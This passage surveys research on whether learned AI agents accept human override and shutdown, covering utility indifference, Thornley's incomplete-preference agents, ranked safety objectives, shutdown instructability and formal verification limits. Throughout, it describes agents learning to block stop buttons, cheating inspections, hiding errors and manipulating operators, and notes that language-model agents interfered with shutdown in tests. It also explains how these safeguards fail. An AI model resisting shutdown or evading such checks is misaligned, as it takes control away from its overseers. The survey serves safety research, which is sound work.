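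However, a controller that does no planning can still learn to avoid being overridden. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that an agent can learn to block access to a stop button without knowing that the button exists. If it happens to lock a door while exploring, and the operator then can't reach the button, the trial lasts longer and earns more reward, so the agent learns to lock the door. Langlois and Everitt's experiment is stronger evidence, because evolution strategies, which just keep what scores well, produced the policy that cheated the inspection.

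People can also do the selecting, as when a company tests twenty versions of a driving network and keeps the one with the fewest interventions by safety drivers. That version is probably a better driver, but it could also be one whose mistakes are harder to notice, since either would lead to fewer interventions. Selecting this way can favor networks that avoid being overridden, even if each version was trained without any overrides.

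Some researchers deliberately use interventions as a training signal so that an agent learns to avoid them, as the title of *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) suggests. This is sensible when an expert can see every error and intervenes only to correct real ones. The signal increasingly rewards the agent for hiding errors as the expert can see fewer of them.

Training can instead make a controller rely on being rescued. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tested simulated robots that learned with a recovery controller ready to take over. On Ant, a four-legged robot, only one of the methods compared still worked after the researchers switched off the recovery controller. A controller that relies on rescue will trigger more overrides than necessary and may fail badly if the override doesn't work.

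Checking that nobody pressed stop during training isn't enough to rule out the problem for agents built on language models, because they can make plans and were trained on a lot of text about people switching machines off. In recent tests, some of them interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task, as *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work.

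## Can a learned agent be proved to accept override?

Researchers have tried three ways to prove that a learned agent will accept override. Some design the agent's objective so that it has no reason to resist. Others define exactly how a controllable agent would behave. The rest try to verify the finished system, whatever its objective.

### Compensating the agent for a stop

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI could respond by seizing control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to detonation, so that it gains nothing by interfering.

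Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, analyzed the mathematics of this idea. They want an objective that does five things:

1. It makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It makes the agent build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
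5. Otherwise, it leaves the agent pursuing its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, a person either presses the button or doesn't, and the agent acts again. U_N is the agent's normal score, and U_S is a score that rewards shutting down. A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work well. If it is too low, the agent gains by preventing the press, and if it is too high, the agent gains by causing one. Utility indifference therefore adds a compensation f, which depends on the agent's first action a:

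score = U_N if nobody presses, and U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E(U_N | no press, a) − E(U_S | press, a)

E(…) is the average the agent expects. Take the delivery robot that earned 10 on the main road but lost it whenever a person stopped the trip, so it took a detour worth 9. Let U_S be 1 if the robot halts after a press and 0 if it drives on. The compensation on the main road is 10 − 1 = 9, so a stopped trip earns 1 + 9 = 10, the same as a completed one, and the robot goes back to the main road. If somebody presses stop, it earns 10 by halting and 9 by driving on, so it halts.

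Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent won't accept any loss on its normal goal to change the chance of a press. Unfortunately, the same theorem means that it won't accept any loss to keep the switch working. For example, if the robot can save 0.1 on its normal goal by leaving its emergency brake uncharged, it will do so, even though it then can't halt after a press.

| | Score without a press | U_S after a press | Compensation | Total after a press |
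|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake charged | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Brake uncharged | 10.1 | 0 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The robot leaves the brake uncharged. A penalty of a million for failing to halt would not change this, because the compensation would also rise by a million. For the same reason, the agent has no incentive to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands.

The agent can also gain by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose it gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected reward is 5. If it builds an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the average reward without a press is 10. The compensation then gives the agent 10 after a press as well, so it builds the arm to get 10 either way.

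*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later variant, causal indifference, which fixes the problem with the brake. The agent imagines one world in which somebody presses the button and another in which nobody does, then adds its scores from both. It ignores its own effect on whether the button is pressed. Charging the brake then scores 10 + 1 = 11 and leaving it uncharged scores 10.1 + 0 = 10.1, so the robot charges it. But it still has no reason to tell the person about a danger that would make them want to press the button.

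### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that helps explain why the problem is so hard to solve. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that the agent plans by reasoning backwards from the end. Such an agent prevents or causes its own shutdown depending on whether it expects to do more good by running or by stopping.

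Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, avoids the theorem by dropping another of its assumptions, that preferences are complete. With complete preferences, a lack of preference is an exact tie, and any small improvement to one option breaks the tie. People often don't choose this way. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

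Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run ends when the agent shuts down. Between runs of different lengths, the agent would choose at random. In the real world it can rarely be sure how long a run will last, so it chooses between actions that make various lengths more or less likely. One of his examples is an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

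| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if it comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its average payoff resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown. Allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, so the agent allows it. This approach is attractive because it works even if the agent has a goal nobody intended, such as caring only about paperclips.

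The general theorem is that such an agent never resists shutdown when resisting is costly, meaning that for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every possible run length and better for at least one. The proof also assumes that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, a customer with no preference between flavors wouldn't bribe the shop to rig a wheel that picks one.

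Thornley thinks resisting almost always leaves the agent worse off, because it uses resources, but he discusses exceptions. The agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the stop button only because that is the most convenient place. Or it might take surviving an attempt to resist as a sign that it is powerful, and so expect 10 paperclips from a late shutdown instead of 2. Resisting is then worse in one column and better in the other, so the theorem doesn't apply. To make the agent useful, Thornley derives a stronger rule that adds up the columns and ignores their probabilities. If each paperclip counts equally, that rule favors resisting by 10 to 4.

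He replies that surviving after almost no effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore resist so weakly that its chance of a late shutdown would rise only from 10% to 10.01%. This is reassuring if low-effort resistance rarely works, but less so if the agent can talk an operator out of pressing the button with one well-chosen sentence.

The agent also won't use resources to make its shutdown *more* likely, so, like the robot with the uncharged brake, it won't use any to keep the switch working. Thornley deliberately leaves repairs out and aims only for agents that don't resist shutdown.

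Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether training can produce the random choice between lengths. Their agents collect coins on small grids, each with a button that delays shutdown. An agent can't remember its earlier choices, and its reward falls if it keeps choosing the same length. With two possible lengths, repeating the first choice multiplies the second run's reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as that length allows.

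On new grids, agents trained with two standard algorithms collected 74% and 75% of the coins available for the length they chose. These scores were 11% and 18% higher than those of agents with an ordinary reward. Their choices between two lengths scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, where 1 is an even split. A constant split of 21 to 79 would score about the same. A language model that answered multiple-choice versions of the task scored 1.0 for coins and 0.96 for randomness.

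These results suggest that the training method works, at least on small problems. But a perfectly trained agent still presses the delay button half the time. Only Thornley's theorem links this behavior to never giving anything up to delay shutdown in an uncertain world, and the experiments don't test that link.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five objectives in order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅ chosen so that success at the task can't compensate for acting without approval. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining a ranking of this kind with incomplete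 preferences. "Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for a loss of a higher-ranked one.

Nayebi's first theorem concerns a single decision in a version of the off-switch game, where the agent can wait, act at once or switch itself off. Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1, the smallest penalty for an irreversible effect is 0.1, and the weights on the agent's five objectives are 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1. These values meet the theorem's conditions. The agent scores +1 on the top objective for waiting and −1 for acting, so acting lowers its weighted score by 2 × 34 = 68. Acting can gain it at most 67 elsewhere: 2 × 22 = 44 on truthfulness, 21 on avoiding irreversible effects and 2 on the task. The agent therefore always waits, even for a person who often makes mistakes.

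The theorem is correct about this agent, but it mostly follows from the agent's definition, since an agent that gets the most reward for waiting will wait. The hard part is training an agent to pursue these objectives and measuring them reliably, which Nayebi describes as the ordinary machine-learning problem that remains. The agent also has to ask before every action, which would overwhelm its operator if it took thousands of actions an hour.

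Another of Nayebi's theorems covers many decisions and allows for errors in learning, but its conditions exclude almost any agent that plans ahead. Each objective's safety margin must be greater than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards and M is the sum of α₁ to α₄ plus the greatest weighted value of the task. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects is less than α₄, which is itself less than a quarter of M because it is the smallest of the first four weights. So γ must be below 1/9, and a reward two steps away counts for less than 1.3% of an immediate one. Choosing larger weights doesn't help, because M grows with them. With γ this small, the bound on the chance of failure over ten steps contains a factor of more than 400 million, so it is informative only if the learning error is very small.

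### What obedience leaves out

Carey and Everitt start from the behavior they want instead of the objective. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It could ignore a request to stop, perhaps by opening a new window, or it could steer the conversation so that the person never asks. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the person requests shutdown, the agent and anything it has created shut down with probability 1.
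- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, continuing would be worse on average than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting down does no harm on average.

Obedience is close to the precedence properties that engineers prove for switches, but it improves on them by ruling out agents that would pass merely because nobody ever makes a request. Its definition considers what would happen if somebody forced a request in any situation, including those where the agent's behavior means that nobody makes one.

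Even so, the delivery robot can be obedient while it drives past a school with nobody watching it. If driving on is worse than stopping, the robot fails the vigilance condition, because the person should press stop and doesn't. An agent fails the caution condition if it takes over a hospital's power supply, so that nobody can switch it off without harming patients.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown-instructable agent benefits the person on average, or at least does no net harm. When stopping is better, the person asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well as one that always stops, and by the caution condition, always stopping does no harm on average.

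The main objection, which the paper itself raises, is that vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the person. An engineer who could write that down exactly could build an agent to pursue it directly and would have much less need for a stop button. Approximations might be possible, such as having a second AI criticize the agent's plans so that the person notices problems. But the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1, and according to the paper, some existing methods would probably fall short of that. The definition also permits some manipulation, as long as the overall effect is good. For example, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

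### Why no procedure can check every program

The remaining route is to examine the finished program rather than the agent's objective. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will always obey a stop command. Suppose one could. Take any program P and build a new program that runs P one step at a time, obeys every stop command until P finishes, and ignores them all afterward. The new program always obeys if and only if P never finishes, so the procedure could decide whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve it for every program.

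This rules out a procedure that is right about every program, but not a proof about a particular one, such as the eight-row table for the stop latch. Engineers can also choose which programs to allow. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, cites eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its checker admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are safe.

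Pérez-Acle asks what a gatekeeper can establish if every verdict needs evidence that a computer can check. If a rule forbids a program from doing something, running the program will eventually reveal any violation, but no set of checkable certificates covers every safe program. If a rule requires a program to eventually answer every request, neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed. This is another reason to give a stop command a deadline.

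A time limit on the program makes every such question answerable, though not always quickly. A program can get the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then do the opposite. Judging that program correctly takes the gatekeeper roughly the whole time limit. Such programs seem to arise rarely by chance. In a simulation with 2.2 million random programs, a 128-step test missed no safety violations among the programs that Pérez-Acle could classify. But a learned agent isn't a random program, and training can favor behavior that passes a check, as it did with the agents that behaved well only under inspection.

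*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts that engineers can verify a fixed, finite system at one moment. But no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to its own program, and the paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for narrow systems whose behavior has stopped changing.

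That goes further than the theorems do. Suppose an agent can repeatedly rewrite its planner but can't alter the stop latch. The proof about the latch still holds after every rewrite, as it does after retraining, even as the agent's behavior changes. Gumbau Mezquita says such shields sacrifice something, such as the system's freedom to modify itself. Here the agent gives up the freedom to rewrite the latch, which needn't stop it from learning anything else.

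Nayebi suggests checking only a fixed number of steps, and states that a randomized method can quickly decide whether the probability of a violation within those steps is exactly zero. This claim looks too strong. If an agent draws 100 random bits and ignores a stop command for only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible results, a checker that samples runs will almost certainly miss the violation.

### A gate between the agent and the world

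Engineers can avoid judging the agent's program by controlling what it can reach. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) proves properties of a system made by McCann's company, Mashin. An AI workflow in this system can't send a web request or write to a database directly. It has to issue a directive, and the system makes four checks before carrying it out. If a check fails, the workflow enters an endless loop with no outside effects. The theorem prover Rocq has checked all 454 theorems in the proofs.

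McCann describes the main theorem as showing that every effect passes the gate, but the published definition of safety is weaker. It uses a flag that is false at the start. Any check turns the flag to true, whether or not the workflow passes the check, and nothing turns it back. The definition allows effects whenever the flag is true. In temporal logic, it amounts to:

(¬effect U check) ∨ □¬effect

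A program that failed one check and then sent many unchecked requests would satisfy this formula. The modeled system doesn't do that, because its code wraps every directive in the checks, and a separate theorem shows that a denied directive has no effect. The stronger property therefore seems to be true, but because of how the system is built, not because of the main theorem.

The proofs also assume that the running software matches the model and that the workflow has no hidden way to affect the world. McCann's team compared the software with the specification on more than 70,000 random inputs and found no mismatches after fixing a bug that appeared on the 188th input.

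None of this is a human override yet, but an engineer could add one by making every check fail while a stop latch is on. That would block new actions but not undo earlier ones. The gate checks whether the agent has permission to act, which McCann distinguishes from judging whether the content is right. If the agent is allowed to send messages to the operator, a misleading one can pass through the gate.

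### Verifying the network itself

The obstacle to verifying a typical neural network of fixed size is its size, not the halting problem, because the network always finishes its calculation. In a common type of network, each neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron therefore has two cases, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks of that size that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Their solver ruled out most of the combinations without trying them. They also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, which suggests that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

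Newer tools calculate limits on the values in whole layers at once. They have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only to prove modest properties, such as that tiny changes to one picture don't change its label. Large language models have billions of parameters, and their possible inputs are far more varied. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Proving how such a model behaves on all of them is far beyond these tools.

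Even a much faster tool would need a property to check. If a driving network has a stop signal among its inputs, an engineer can easily require that the output be full braking for every input in which *stop* is 1. But a latch outside the network does the same job and is much simpler to verify. The latch can't guarantee that the network won't make people less likely to press stop. That property depends on how a person responds, so it can't be stated in terms of the network's inputs and outputs alone. For example, the message "all systems normal" is helpful when true but dangerous when false, and the network's inputs may not contain enough information to determine whether it is true.

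### Proofs that include a model of the world

Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" agree that a proof about the network alone isn't enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes an approach that combines a model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces either a proof or a limit on the probability of harm, which others can check.

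A learned agent's network can remain a black box if a verifier checks each plan the network proposes, so the limits of neural network verification are less of an obstacle than they might seem. AI systems can write much of the models and proofs. A small trusted program can check a proof no matter who wrote it, so people would mainly have to review the world model and the specification. Unlike a test result, a proof about a plan doesn't depend on the agent behaving the same way outside testing.

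Critics reply that the world model is the hardest part. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has sufficiently accurate models of things like the human body. Better methods for writing proofs wouldn't supply the measurements those models lack.

For overrides, both sides are partly right. It is feasible to model a latch, a motor and a brake adequately, but not to model whether a message will discourage an operator from pressing stop. The usual cautious solution is to assume the operator might respond in any way, but then the verifier will always find a case in which even a truthful message leads the operator not to press. The only plan that could pass verification would be to tell the operator nothing, which is hardly safer.

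### Training for what nobody can prove

Developers can still train models to accept override without proving that the models will do so. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's report, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

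The ranking resembles Nayebi's, but it is a target for training, without weights, a model or a theorem. One advantage of a written code is that it can include requirements nobody knows how to express as a formula, such as not working around the rules. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it, and intends to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.
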